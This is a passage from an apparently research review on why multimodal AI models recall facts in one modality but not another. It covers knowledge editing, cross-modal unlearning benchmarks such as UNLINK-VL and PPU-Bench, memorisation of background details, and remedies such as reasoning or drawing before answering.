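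A comparison of two 13.5-billion-parameter models avoids the problem because both saw the same number of image tokens. The model that received images from the start averaged 41.4% on reading tests, and the one that received them only in the last 40% of training averaged 40.7%. Any effect of timing on reading appears to be small at this scale. In a separate set of smaller models, all given the same amount of training after images were introduced, a longer text-only start led to less attention on the image tokens. This might make it harder to recall a fact from a picture, but Han and colleagues did not test recall of particular facts. A direct test would teach the same invented facts to one model throughout pretraining and to another at the end, then compare their cross-modal gaps.

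### From edited text to pictures

Language and reading images both improve drawing, but Gao and colleagues found that models edited to state a changed fact usually did not show it in pictures when the request didn't name the change. Each edit gave a model a new answer to one prompt, such as completing "The color of the tomato is" with "blue".

Gao and colleagues made 2,971 edits, of which 964 changed a visible attribute, such as an object's colour, material or shape, and 2,007 changed a relation that a picture could show, such as a person's occupation. An edit counted as successful in text if the model's most likely next token matched the start of the new answer. Qwen3-VL-235B scored the pictures by judging whether each one clearly showed the new fact. They also tried prompting the edited model to write down facts about the subject before drawing it.

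The table shows the results in percentages for one of their three editing methods, PMET.

| Model | New answer to the editing prompt | New answer in written reasoning | Correct picture, drawn directly | Correct picture, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 53.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 52.0 | 11.4 | 16.0 |

Some of the very large drop from the first column to the third is not a cross-modal gap, because the edits were fragile even in text. For the attribute edits, success fell by about 70% when the prompt placed the object in a realistic scene, even though the prompt still named the object and the attribute. A request for a picture differs from the editing prompt at least as much as those scene prompts do. To isolate the effect of modality, the text questions would have to differ from the editing prompt about as much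 as the picture requests do.

Some of the drop is also unrelated to recall. BLIP3o-4B wrote the new answer in its reasoning for 53.2% of the edits but drew it for only 19.3%, so it drew the new fact in at most about 36% of the cases where it had written it down. The corresponding figures are 53% for Ovis-U1 and 31% for OmniGen2. The models may be unable to draw something as odd as a cube-shaped watermelon, or their tendency to draw the usual version may outweigh the written description. Shape was the hardest attribute to draw correctly after reasoning, and size was the easiest. Among relations, occupation was the easiest, since a uniform or a tool can show it, while pictures rarely show who created something.

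Two more tests would make the scores easier to interpret. Explicitly asking an unedited model for a blue tomato would show how often it can draw one at all. Giving an unedited model the neutral prompts would show how often a picture passes by chance, but Gao and colleagues do not report such scores.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the connection between the backbone and the image generator. The generator receives only the vectors that the backbone produces for the prompt, and an edit can alter these enough to change the next word but too little to change the picture. In Ovis-U1, a fixed matrix also shrinks the vectors from 4,096 entries to 1,536 before they reach the generator. About 35% of the edit's effect, measured as squared length, remained after this step, close to the 37.5% expected for a change in a random direction. The other two models have no such matrix and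 still failed on most edits, so the matrix cannot be the general cause. When the models reasoned before generating the picture, the edit's change to the vectors reaching the generator became 8.6 times as large in Ovis-U1 but only about twice as large in BLIP3o-4B, which fits how much each model's pictures improved.

In these tests, the new fact conflicted with what the model had learned about ordinary tomatoes. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoided this conflict in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* by inventing characters. They fine-tuned the language side of several unified models on the characters' profiles, then asked for pictures that depended on those profiles. Most types of model failed, and written reasoning helped substantially. Old knowledge overriding the new therefore does not fully explain the failures.

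Niu and colleagues saw signs of transfer without reasoning in models that use learned query vectors to pass information from the backbone to the generator. BLIP3o-4B, which works this way, had the best score for direct drawing in Gao and colleagues' test and gained the least from reasoning.

A model has the same difficulty when it has to work out the answer instead of remembering it. Niu and colleagues gave BAGEL image prompts such as "the same number of erasers as calculated by 3 - 2", along with puzzles in which letters stood for animals. It succeeded on about 3% of these tasks when it drew immediately and 51% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

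## Removing a fact in one modality while it survives in the other

If a model can recall a fact in one modality and not the other, it may also be possible to remove the fact from only one. This matters when people ask a company to delete information about them from its model, a right that European and Californian privacy laws provide. The company might train the model not to answer written questions that name the person, but a user could still get the answers by uploading a photograph of them.

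### Teaching Gemma 3 the wrong names

Wen and colleagues tested unlearning on the Gemma 3 models from their main experiment, which had learned the names of invented people from photographs alone or descriptions alone. They gave every person a new name and continued training, using either photographs or descriptions. They then measured the percentage by which accuracy on the original names fell, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.36 to 0.18 both count as 50%.

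| Original names learned from | Wrong names taught with | Effect on recall of the original names |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Similar drops on descriptions and photographs |
| Photographs | Photographs | Similar drops on descriptions and photographs |
| Photographs | Descriptions | Large drop on descriptions, small drop on photographs |
| Descriptions | Photographs | Larger drop on photographs than on descriptions |

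Models forgot the original names about equally in both modalities only when the wrong names were taught in the same modality as the original ones. A likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions uses what it learned from them to name people in photographs, so new training that changes the link between description and name weakens both kinds of recall. Teaching the wrong names with photographs may instead create a separate link from the photograph to the new name and leave much of the old link in place.

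A personal assistant that learned a friend's name from labeled photographs could therefore seem to forget it after text-based unlearning, yet still name the friend in a new picture. Developers could avoid this by unlearning in the modality the model learned from, but they often won't know which one it was. A well-known person appears in both text and pictures, and few companies could trace every training example that contributed to what the model knows.

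### Whether a new name removes the old one

A drop in accuracy on the old name only means that the model now gives another answer a higher probability. Suppose it gave the old name a probability of 0.95 before retraining. Afterwards, it gives the new name 0.90, the old name 0.08, and all other names combined 0.02. It no longer answers with the old name, but it still gives that name a much higher probability than any name except the new one.

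Invented people allow a stricter test because the original Gemma 3 never encountered them, so it can serve as the baseline for complete removal. After successful unlearning, a model should assign the old name no higher probability than the original Gemma 3 does, and should take just as long to learn it. Relearning time matters because Han and colleagues' models learned a missing colour or shape faster if they had been trained to draw it, even when they had previously been unable to name it, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

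Overwriting can be useful even if it fails this test. If the only concern is that an assistant might address someone by a former name, making it use the new one may be enough. Overwriting is much less suitable for a deletion request, because the model still treats the person as a known individual and now also stores false information about them.

A person may also remain identifiable after a model stops answering direct questions about them. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught VLMs about 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of personal records and relationships, then tried to make the models forget five of them. One method, which changed selected weights in the language part of Qwen3-VL-4B, reduced correct answers to direct questions about the five people's details from 98.6% to 44.8%. The model still answered 93.7% of such questions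 about everyone else correctly.

The model's ability to identify the five from a picture, record or personal detail fell less, from 70.0% to 49.1%. On questions that combined clues about their relationships, it scored 71.1% before unlearning and 75.6% afterwards. With so few people to forget, that rise probably amounts to only a couple of questions, but there is no sign of forgetting.

Sun and colleagues also found no single part of the model that controlled access to a person's identity. In the 2-billion-parameter version, changing only the vision part reduced answers about personal details the most. In the 8-billion-parameter version, changing only the language part reduced those answers the most, while changing the vision part was most effective at stopping the model from identifying the people.

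### UNLINK-VL and 250 familiar entities

Each model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had learned the names in only one modality. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied real entities that models already knew by both name and picture. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, has 250 entities, including people, landmarks, films and games. They kept only entities that both the Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision families recognised from the name and from each of two pictures. They used one picture for unlearning and the other for testing.

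Each fact has two questions, which differ only in whether they name the subject or show a picture. For example, one asks for Taylor Swift's place of birth, and the other shows her picture and asks where the person in the image was born. The unlearning passages also come in a name version and a picture version. Even the picture version gives the birthplace in words, so "image unlearning" here means training on a picture together with text that leaves out the name.

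Liu and colleagues compared four methods:

- Gradient ascent makes the true passage less likely.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) teaches the model to prefer a false version of the passage to the true one.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation) also makes the true passage less likely, but pushes less hard as its probability falls below the original model's.
- Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the entity with a reply such as "I don't know".

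They tried each method with LoRA and with full-parameter training. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They included the Llama model because it combines images and text differently. The results below are for the two Qwen models.

Full-parameter NPO removed the most knowledge from Qwen3-VL-8B. After text unlearning, accuracy on text questions fell from 85.1% to 49.8%, while accuracy on picture questions fell from 82.6% to 71.0%. The relative drops are

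text: (85.1 − 49.8) ÷ 85.1 = 41.5%

pictures: (82.6 − 71.0) ÷ 82.6 = 14.0%

The two differ by 27.4 points here, a gap Liu and colleagues call the penalty for crossing modalities. The table also gives the relative drop on facts about related entities, which the model was supposed to keep.

| Unlearning | Test | Accuracy on target facts (%) | Relative drop on target facts | Relative drop on related entities |
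|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1 to 49.8 | 41.5% | 18.1% |
| Text | Pictures | 82.6 to 71.0 | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Image | Pictures | 82.6 to 45.2 | 45.3% | 18.2% |
| Image | Text | 85.1 to 62.9 | 26.1% | 15.2% |

Image unlearning carried over better than text unlearning, with a penalty of 19.2 points. Image unlearning had the advantage with all four methods, under both LoRA and full-parameter training. Across these eight comparisons, the penalty averaged 21.2 points after text unlearning and 12.2 points after image unlearning.

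The penalty tends to grow as unlearning becomes stronger, much as the cross-modal gap depends on how much a model has learned. The share of the drop that carries over to the other modality is therefore a fairer measure. For full-parameter NPO, this share was 34% (14.0 ÷ 41.5) from text to pictures and 58% from pictures to text. Over all eight comparisons, it averaged about 28% and 62%, respectively.

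Even the 28% probably overstates how much targeted forgetting carried over from text to pictures. In the second row of the table, accuracy fell slightly more on the related entities than on the targets, which is typical of the eight comparisons. When Liu and colleagues unlearned in text and tested with pictures, the relative drop was on average 1.4 points smaller for the targets than for the related entities. Gradient ascent damaged the related entities unusually heavily, but even with it excluded, the targets lost less than one point more than the related entities. After image unlearning, by contrast, text recall of the targets fell an average of 8.6 points more than recall of the related entities.

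Related entities are a demanding comparison, because unlearning facts about one singer may well disturb facts about another. Even so, when the question came with a picture, the text-unlearned models performed almost the same on facts they were supposed to forget as on facts they were supposed to keep.

For example, when asked by name where Taylor Swift was born, the model replied after text unlearning with full-parameter NPO that it did not know the exact location. When shown her picture, it correctly answered "West Reading". After image unlearning, it declined to give the town in both cases.

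### What the unlearned models could still recall

All of these models retained much of the information about the targets. The lowest accuracy on target facts was 45.2%, and rewording the questions raised the scores. After text unlearning with full-parameter NPO, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 49.8% of the original text questions and 55.6% of the paraphrases correctly, although it had scored slightly lower on the paraphrases before unlearning.

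Removal also had less effect on questions that joined two facts. Accuracy on these fell from 69.7% to 53.1%, a relative drop of 24%, compared with 41.5% for direct questions. A model that has lost the first fact should be unable to reach the second, so Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge is recoverable. Guessing may explain part of the result, because a model that has forgotten Taylor Swift's home town but knows she is American could still answer a question about the leader of the country where she was born. Asking the same questions about entities the model has never encountered would show how often such guesses succeed.

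Changing all the weights removed more of the target facts than LoRA did, leaving accuracy on them 3.8 to 13.2 points lower. But it also did more damage to knowledge of related entities, where accuracy was 5.3 to 9.1 points lower than with LoRA. General abilities mostly survived LoRA training. One of the largest losses was on ScienceQA, a science test, where gradient ascent reduced the score from 74.3 to about 68.5.

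The problem persisted in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, where the penalties with LoRA were 14.0 to 16.2 points after text unlearning and 6.3 to 10.3 points after image unlearning. The shares that carried over were almost the same as in the 8-billion-parameter model. Model size also made little difference to transfer in Wen and colleagues' main experiment.

It is unclear why image unlearning carries over better than text unlearning. Text unlearning may mainly change how the early layers respond to the entity's name, which a picture does not contain. With a picture, the model must first identify the entity, so image unlearning may act more on later steps that text questions also use. But image unlearning could also have changed only the parts that process pictures, and its incomplete transfer suggests that some of the change was there. Copying internal vectors between the original and unlearned models,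 as in the experiments on late recognition, could show where each method acts.

### When image unlearning does not reach text

*PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no transfer from image unlearning to text in some cases. The benchmark has about 24,000 questions about 500 public figures, half with pictures and half in text alone. Like the work of Liu and colleagues, it uses facts that the models already knew.

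They tested several methods, including gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on the facts to keep. The table shows its results for Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about the facts to forget. For the last row, Guang and colleagues added a penalty whenever a fact to forget was not clearly less likely than the facts to keep about the same person.

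| What the model had to forget | Picture questions (%) | Text questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about 30% of the people | 60.4 to 14.0 | 60.0 to 62.3 |
| Sensitive facts about each person | 65.3 to 34.8 | 60.2 to 31.2 |
| Facts chosen individually for each person | 62.5 to 58.9 | 57.5 to 52.7 |
| The same individually chosen facts, with the added penalty | 62.5 to 23.5 | 57.5 to 32.3 |

In the first row, the model seems to have lost almost all of the facts when the question uses a picture, but none when it uses a name. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 62.7% to 10.7% on picture questions and staying at about 63% in text. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models probably often chose the "I don't know" option on picture questions.

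Guang and colleagues conclude that the training suppressed visual identity and left the facts intact. This is plausible because the model could satisfy the training by not answering when shown certain people's faces, without changing what it associated with their names.

That shortcut fails in the second row because the model must still answer other questions about the same face. In that test, forgetting carried over almost completely to text. However, the model may have used a different shortcut. Sensitive questions concern subjects such as illness and legal trouble, and they are worded much the same whether the person is identified by a picture or a name. The model could have learned to avoid such questions without forgetting the particular facts.

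The third row supports this suspicion. Here, three language models chose the facts each person would probably want removed, so question type was a less reliable guide, and gradient difference removed very little in either modality.

With the added penalty, it removed much more. The relative drop was 62% with pictures and 44% in text, while accuracy on the facts to be kept fell by less than one point in both. This is the best evidence in the four rows that image unlearning can also remove particular facts from text recall. To do this, the unlearning apparently has to make the model distinguish between facts about the same person, not only between people.

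The first shortcut may have affected UNLINK-VL less because its unlearning data covered only the target entities. The data didn't reward the model for limiting the change to particular faces, so the effect could spread more easily to text. It also spread to related entities, where accuracy fell by 15% to 18% with full-parameter NPO. A fair comparison of the two benchmarks would use the same unlearning method and require the model to retain the same facts.

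### Disagreement over which direction is stronger

Studies of removing unwanted behaviour tend to find that unlearning works better with text than with images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that, for harmful content in older models, unlearning carried over better from text to images than from images to text, and that the amount of transfer depended on the model's architecture. *Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that text-rich training data for unlearning suppressed unsafe answers better than images alone.

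In Yao and colleagues' experiments, however, the best results came from mixing text examples with examples that kept their pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's combined score for suppressing unsafe answers and remaining useful was 0.575 when all the examples were text and 0.524 when all of them kept their pictures. Converting only some of the examples to text raised the score to as much as 0.847. Yao and colleagues argue that text makes it clearer which behaviour to suppress, while pictures help preserve the model's ability to use visual evidence.

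These results may be compatible with UNLINK-VL. A model can learn to refuse a whole subject, which it may recognise equally well from a picture or a caption. To forget Taylor Swift's birthplace, however, it has to stop connecting one person with one place while still answering similar questions about other people. Liu and colleagues also used much newer models. Nobody seems to have compared removing facts with removing unwanted behaviour in the same model with the same method, which would be the obvious way to separate these explanations.

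Refusal can also depend on how a request is worded. In Aerni and colleagues' experiments on unified models, refusal rates varied widely between training runs, but the models consistently refused less often when a request used an uncommon expression.

Other benchmarks give less information about direction but also support testing both modalities. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) found that switching the modality of the unlearning data often left knowledge behind in the other. *OFFSIDE* (2025), which used football transfer rumours, found that unlearned rumours were easy to recover. In *UMU-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked paired questions about 500 invented and 153 real people. Unlearning with text or images worked best on questions in the same modality, and using both kinds of data improved forgetting in both.

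### Benchmarks with facts the models never learned

A model that never learned a fact will fail to recall it after unlearning, so the unlearning will look successful. This is a serious problem for FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench. Kwon and colleagues found that models had mostly failed to learn about the invented people in both datasets. They also traced the internal processing of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found layers that supported recall of real public figures, but no coherent equivalent for the invented people in FIUBench.

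UMU-Bench may have the same problem, because it probably shares much of its data with MLLMU-Bench. Guang and colleagues list the same numbers of people, images and questions for both. Wang and colleagues measured how far scores fell from their starting point, which at least avoids mistaking a low score for a large drop. But if a model barely recalled a fact to begin with, its score can fall only slightly, whatever the method. The apparent transfer would also be distorted if the models had learned the text versions better than the picture versions, or the reverse.

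UNLINK-VL and PPU-Bench are more reliable on this point because their models could already recall the facts before unlearning. Wen and colleagues' models could too, with a source accuracy of 1.00.

Kwon and colleagues' own dataset, ReMem, has many more pictures and questions for each person. After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B recalled 91.5% of the details in questions it had seen and 81.3% in new ones. NPO, the most effective method for removing these details, still left 21.8% of the exact details recoverable when the question gave the person's name along with a picture. On new questions and pictures, the figure was 32.1%. Recall of details about the other people, which the model was supposed to keep, fell to 50.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, 36.1% of the details meant to be removed remained.

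They also tried to measure whether unlearning had removed a fact or only hidden it. Their Exposure score ranks the correct value, such as a person's job, among all the values of that kind in the dataset:

Exposure = (number of values − rank of the correct value) ÷ (number of values − 1) × 100

Exposure is 100 if the model ranks the correct value as the most likely and 0 if it ranks it as the least likely. After NPO, the average Exposure was about 52. Kwon and colleagues call this high and suggest that the model may only be masking the information.

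But a random ranking would average 50, so a model with no idea which value was correct would be expected to score about 52. The score may also be too insensitive to settle the matter, since after DPO the model still gave 42% of the target details correctly, yet its Exposure was only 55. Interpreting these numbers would require scores for the same model before unlearning and for a model that had never seen the people.

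### Private details in the background of a picture

A deletion request could also concern something nobody meant the model to learn, such as a phone number on a note in the background of a photograph. Wen and colleagues' model incidentally memorised the favourite numbers on its training photographs, although it only had to learn the names. It could almost never state the numbers, but its loss on the name distinguished correct numbers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.70.

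An AUC of 0.70 means that, given a random photograph with the correct number and a random one with a wrong number, the loss will be lower for the correct one about 70% of the time. The AUC was close to 0.50 at the start of training, so the difference must have come from training.

Each person had their own number, so a model could use it as an extra clue to the name, although Wen and colleagues describe the number as unrelated to the task. Training therefore encouraged the model to connect the number with the name. It never required the model to produce the number, which may be why direct questions failed, as they do in the reversal curse.

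Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, placed invented usernames and ID numbers at random on pictures from ordinary question-answering datasets, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on them. These details were irrelevant to the task, since a random username cannot help predict the answers across a large dataset. In a small batch of training examples, however, a username may by chance appear mostly with one kind of answer, and the model may briefly learn from that coincidence.

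The researchers tested this by comparing the weight updates from the same batch with and without the added details. With Qwen-VL and images from the COCO dataset, the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for single examples and 0.967 for batches of eight. So the details changed the updates more when batches were smaller, as the explanation predicts. This doesn't show that the model kept the details, because later updates could cancel the effect.

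To test whether fine-tuning left lasting traces in Qwen-VL, Ju and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal vectors to distinguish usernames in the fine-tuning pictures from similar usernames the model had not seen. The probe was right 85.5% of the time even before fine-tuning, presumably because it could learn the few names in each group from the test pictures themselves. Its accuracy rose to over 90% after fine-tuning, and this rise is better evidence of memorisation than the high score.

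They also report that a probe reached over 90% accuracy when they asked the model for the ID number that went with a visible username, and conclude that the model had linked the two. But the probe only had to decide which group the username belonged to, not identify the number, and the username was still in the picture. The model never gave the right ID when asked for it directly. A more convincing test would show the model a familiar username with either its own ID or another familiar ID and compare the losses, as Wen and colleagues did with favourite numbers.

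Unlearning tests that ask the model questions would miss traces like these. If a model cannot state a phone number before unlearning, its failure to do so afterwards does not show that the number was removed. Comparing the model's losses before and after unlearning would be more useful. Neither study tested whether unlearning a person's name also removes what the model retained from the background of their pictures.

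## What narrows the gap

Some remedies for the cross-modal gap change how a model is trained, and others change only how it answers. The second kind can also help diagnose the problem, because if a model answers correctly after a change that adds no information about the fact, the fact must already have been in its weights.

### Captioned pictures in the training data

Wen and colleagues raised the transfer rate by adding captioned pictures to the training data. While Gemma 3 learned people's names from photographs or descriptions, they also trained it to describe pictures, so that its training included images and text together. Using more varied training material or a larger model did not raise the transfer rate.

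Wen and colleagues tried two sources of captioned pictures. One was held-out photographs and descriptions of the same kind as those in their dataset, and the other was COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with short captions. With their own pairs, target accuracy was consistently higher for a given source accuracy, whether the model had learned the names from photographs or descriptions. With COCO, it hardly changed. They show the improvement only in a graph and don't state how much of the gap remained.

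The result has two possible explanations, because the paper describes the useful pairs only as held out and closely resembling the training data. If the pairs showed the same 100 people, they supplied the missing modality indirectly. A model that had learned Hana's name from descriptions would also see her photograph next to a description that left out only her name. If the pairs showed other people, the model must have become better at relating this kind of photograph to this kind of description, and the improvement should extend to people it learns about later. Adding pairs for half of the people and testing the model on the other half would distinguish the two explanations.

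The failure of COCO captions to narrow the gap is inconclusive. Gemma 3 had already been trained on a great many images with text, so adding a few more ordinary captions may have had no effect. COCO captions also rarely describe a person's hair, clothes and accessories in detail, so detailed descriptions of photographs of real people would be a better comparison.

For a personal assistant, it is easy to caption the user's photographs but hard to make photographs from descriptions, because a picture generated from a message about a real friend would show someone else's face.

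### Training the connection on facts

Ashok and colleagues propose adding factual questions about the things in pictures to an earlier stage of training. In this stage, the first for a model like LLaVA, developers train the module that connects the image encoder to the backbone, usually by having the model produce captions. Ashok and colleagues reason that most VLMs can already recall some facts from pictures, so the architecture does not rule out such recall.

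The idea fits the evidence on late recognition. To caption a photograph of Stonehenge, the backbone only has to identify it by the time it writes the name. Training on a question about the year Stonehenge was legally protected would also reward the module for producing vectors that help the backbone retrieve facts. But Ashok and colleagues did not test the proposal, and the module might just learn the answers for the entities in its training questions. A test would need entities that do not appear in those questions.

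Training the connection alone may also be too limited. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) studied a related gap, in which VLMs do worse on a question when it appears as a picture of text. Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, reduced this gap by a factor of ten or more in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. Training only the image encoder gave 85.3% accuracy on the picture version, compared with 92.7% for training only the language model and 92.6% for training both. However, this task required the models to read a question rather than recall facts about something in a photograph.

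Another option is to train the whole model on far more images. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen2.5-VL has little or no gap, but they note that such training takes orders of magnitude more data and computing than building a LLaVA model.

### Practice questions about other entities

Li and colleagues tested whether practice in answering questions about some entities helps a model answer questions about others that it has only learned to draw. They split the 50 invented entities in each of seven categories into two equal groups. The models practised drawing all the entities but answering questions about only one group from each category.

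There were two kinds of practice. Textual alignment used ten text questions about each entity in the first group, with answers that gave brief reasoning and then the value. Interleaved alignment added examples in which the model had to reason in text, draw the object, describe what the drawing showed and then answer. The final test used text questions about the other group, and the models answered without drawing.

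| Model | No practice questions (%) | Textual alignment (%) | Interleaved alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.86 (31 of 350) | 15.43 (27 of 175) | 17.14 (30 of 175) |
| GLM-Omni | 14.57 (51 of 350) | 12.57 (22 of 175) | 26.86 (47 of 175) |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.00 (70 of 350) | 28.00 (49 of 175) | 28.57 (50 of 175) |

The first column covers all 50 entities in each category, while the other two cover only the 25 without practice questions. The first column's scores of 2% and 14% confirm this, since they are impossible with 25 questions. If Li and colleagues divided the entities at random, the mismatch adds noise without favouring either condition. SenseNova-U1's rise from 20% to 28% is about twice its standard error.

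The two kinds of practice are easier to compare because both columns use the same entities. Li and colleagues report that interleaved alignment had the higher average in all three models, but most of the advantage came from GLM-Omni, which gave 25 more correct answers. BAGEL gave three more and SenseNova-U1 only one.

BAGEL's scores after practice are also close to the 15.96% expected from guessing. On the question of which country is larger, its score rose from 24% to 52%, but guessing would give 50%. BAGEL may have learned what kind of answer to give without being able to retrieve the facts.

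The evidence from GLM-Omni is much stronger. With interleaved alignment, its score rose from 12% to 64% on badge shapes and from 0% to 40% on flag stripes. Guessing almost never gives the right stripes, so the model must have used what it had learned from drawing those flags. The practice examples of both kinds made up only about 1% of its training mixture.

Li and colleagues then repeated GLM-Omni's training without counting errors in the drawings inside the interleaved examples. The model still saw the same sequences and learned from their text, but its average fell from 26.86% to 13.71%, close to the result for textual alignment. Learning to produce the drawing as part of the answer therefore seems to matter, though they did not repeat this test on the other models. GLM-Omni may have benefited most because, unlike BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, it learns text and image tokens with a single training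 objective.

Neither kind of practice helped with jersey numbers or book titles in the second group, where all three models scored zero. After textual alignment, they gave the right number for 72% of the players they had practised on and the right title for 76% to 96% of the books they had practised on. This may be because the models need practice in stating each value. Questions about 25 badges can cover all five shapes several times, but questions about 25 players can cover at most a quarter of the possible numbers. Using the same jersey numbers in both groups would test this.

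Li and colleagues also found that models were usually more likely to state a fact if they could draw it. After interleaved alignment, SenseNova-U1 correctly answered questions about 44% of the entities it drew correctly and 8% of the others. The link may only reflect differences between categories, because shape and country size were easy both to draw and to state. Comparing entities within each category would be more informative.

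### Writing before answering

Telling a model to use what it learned in the other modality does not seem to help. Wen and colleagues tried adding "Try to recall knowledge learned from another domain" to the question, and a second prompt that mentioned images and descriptions specifically, but neither made a significant difference. These prompts did not ask the model to describe a photograph in words, which might have been more useful.

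Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Venhoff and colleagues expected this to help because writing the entity's name turns it into input text. They repeated their comparison of 14 VLMs with such a prompt, for both the picture questions and the text-only versions. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| VLM | By name, direct | By name, with reasoning | By picture, direct | By picture, with reasoning |
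|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 35 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 46 | 23 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 72 | 56 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 35 | 28 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 53 | 46 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 79 | 73 | 79 |

Across all 14 models, reasoning added an average of about 8 points with pictures and 4 with names, so about half of the improvement with pictures might be a general benefit of reasoning. The rest would be a narrowing of the gap. Pixtral-Large's gap shrank from 12 points to 1, and GPT-4o's disappeared.

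The LLaVA models benefited less. The gap halved for LLaVA-1.5-13B and stayed at 18 points for LLaVA-MORE-8B. LLaVA-1.5-7B did no better with pictures, while its text-only backbone improved by 5 points. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with pictures to less structured answers. A model apparently has to be fairly good at written reasoning before this remedy works.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's original gap of 2 points cannot explain its gain of 15 points. Reasoning may also have helped the VLM retrieve facts that its original backbone, which answered the questions that named the entity, never learned. This explanation does not work for Gemma-3-27B, which answered both versions itself and had no gap, yet gained 11 points with pictures and 7 with names. Asking only for the entity's name, without further reasoning, would show how much of the benefit comes from naming it.

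Writing the name cannot help when the model does not recognise what it sees, and Venhoff and colleagues tested only entities that each VLM had already identified. Ashok and colleagues also object that extra text makes every answer slower and more expensive, and that in a crowded picture the model may name several things and leave out the one that matters, or name something that is not there. They also cite evidence that VLMs rely more on text than on pictures when the two conflict, so a mistake in the written description could override what the picture shows.

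The model would use less computation if it reasoned only when it needed to. Ashok and colleagues trained a probe on LLaVA's internal vectors to predict when the model would fail to recall a fact from a picture. On everyday objects, food and landmarks, the probe was right 93% to 98% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53% to 66% for always predicting the more common outcome. On OKVQA, a set of less controlled questions about pictures, it was right only 64% of the time, compared with a baseline of 51%.

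*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* used similar probes to choose a remedy before the model answered. Depending on the predicted problem, the system repaired the image, helped the model recognise the entity, reworded the question or supplied factual evidence. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but much of this gain may come from giving the model information it did not have, so the figure does not measure better recall. The probes were also only weakly able to distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it failed to retrieve.

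### Drawing before answering

A unified model can draw a picture and read the answer from it. Aerni and colleagues suggested this as a remedy for modal aphasia, and Li and colleagues tested it on their models after interleaved alignment. Average accuracy on the entities without practice questions rose from 17.14% to 20.57% in BAGEL, from 26.86% to 41.14% in GLM-Omni and from 28.57% to 34.86% in SenseNova-U1.

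The largest qualitative change was on jersey numbers, where all three models had scored zero. GLM-Omni now gave 9 of the 25 numbers correctly, SenseNova-U1 gave 5 and BAGEL gave 1. Asked about the jersey of a player called Dulmark, SenseNova-U1 described it and gave the number as 69 when answering in text alone. When it drew the jersey first, it drew the number 31 and then gave that number, which was correct. The question didn't contain the number, so it must have come from the model's weights.

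Before any practice questions, SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly when given captions from its training, but it still answered only 20% of the questions correctly when it drew first. It may have drawn the wrong number when the prompt was a question instead of a familiar caption, or it may have misread its own drawing. Grading the drawings it made while answering would show which happened more often.

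Scores for book titles stayed at zero in all three models. The grading may be partly responsible, since it allowed small spelling mistakes in drawings but not in text answers. A model that drew a slightly misspelled title and read it accurately would fail.

This remedy requires a model that can generate images, and the model must generate one for every question. It also does not fix the original weakness, because the model still cannot state the number without drawing it.

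### Storing a fact and retrieving it

These results suggest that models often store facts they fail to recall when asked in the other modality. Two studies of text-only recall help explain how this can happen.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small language models in two stages. In the first, one model saw facts about invented countries only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both models were trained identically on new facts, all written as statements.

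Both then completed more than 99% of the new statements correctly. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first model answered 0.0% correctly and the second 97.7%. Both were trained the same way on the new facts, so the second model must have learned in advance how to retrieve facts from this kind of prompt.

The earlier facts did not have to be true. A model that had practised one other form with wrong capitals answered 63.9% of the list items correctly, and one that had practised with currencies answered 90.0%. Training the first model, which had scored zero, for four times as long on the new statements did not raise its score.

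Jang and colleagues also changed the model's internal vector just before the answer. Replacing the vector from a list item with one from a statement raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, and the reverse replacement lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. A vector from a statement about a different country worked almost as well, so the vector was not supplying the answer.

Li and colleagues' practice questions resemble the first stage of this experiment because they improved answers about entities they never mentioned. But Jang and colleagues' models could already write each capital after a statement, whereas Li and colleagues' models had only drawn the values for the tested entities, so they also had to connect what they had drawn with a word to answer in text. Researchers could test what the practice taught by giving the practice badges the wrong shapes. If scores on the other badges still improved,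 the practice would have taught the model how to respond to a text question. If scores fell, it would probably have taught the model which word goes with each drawn shape.

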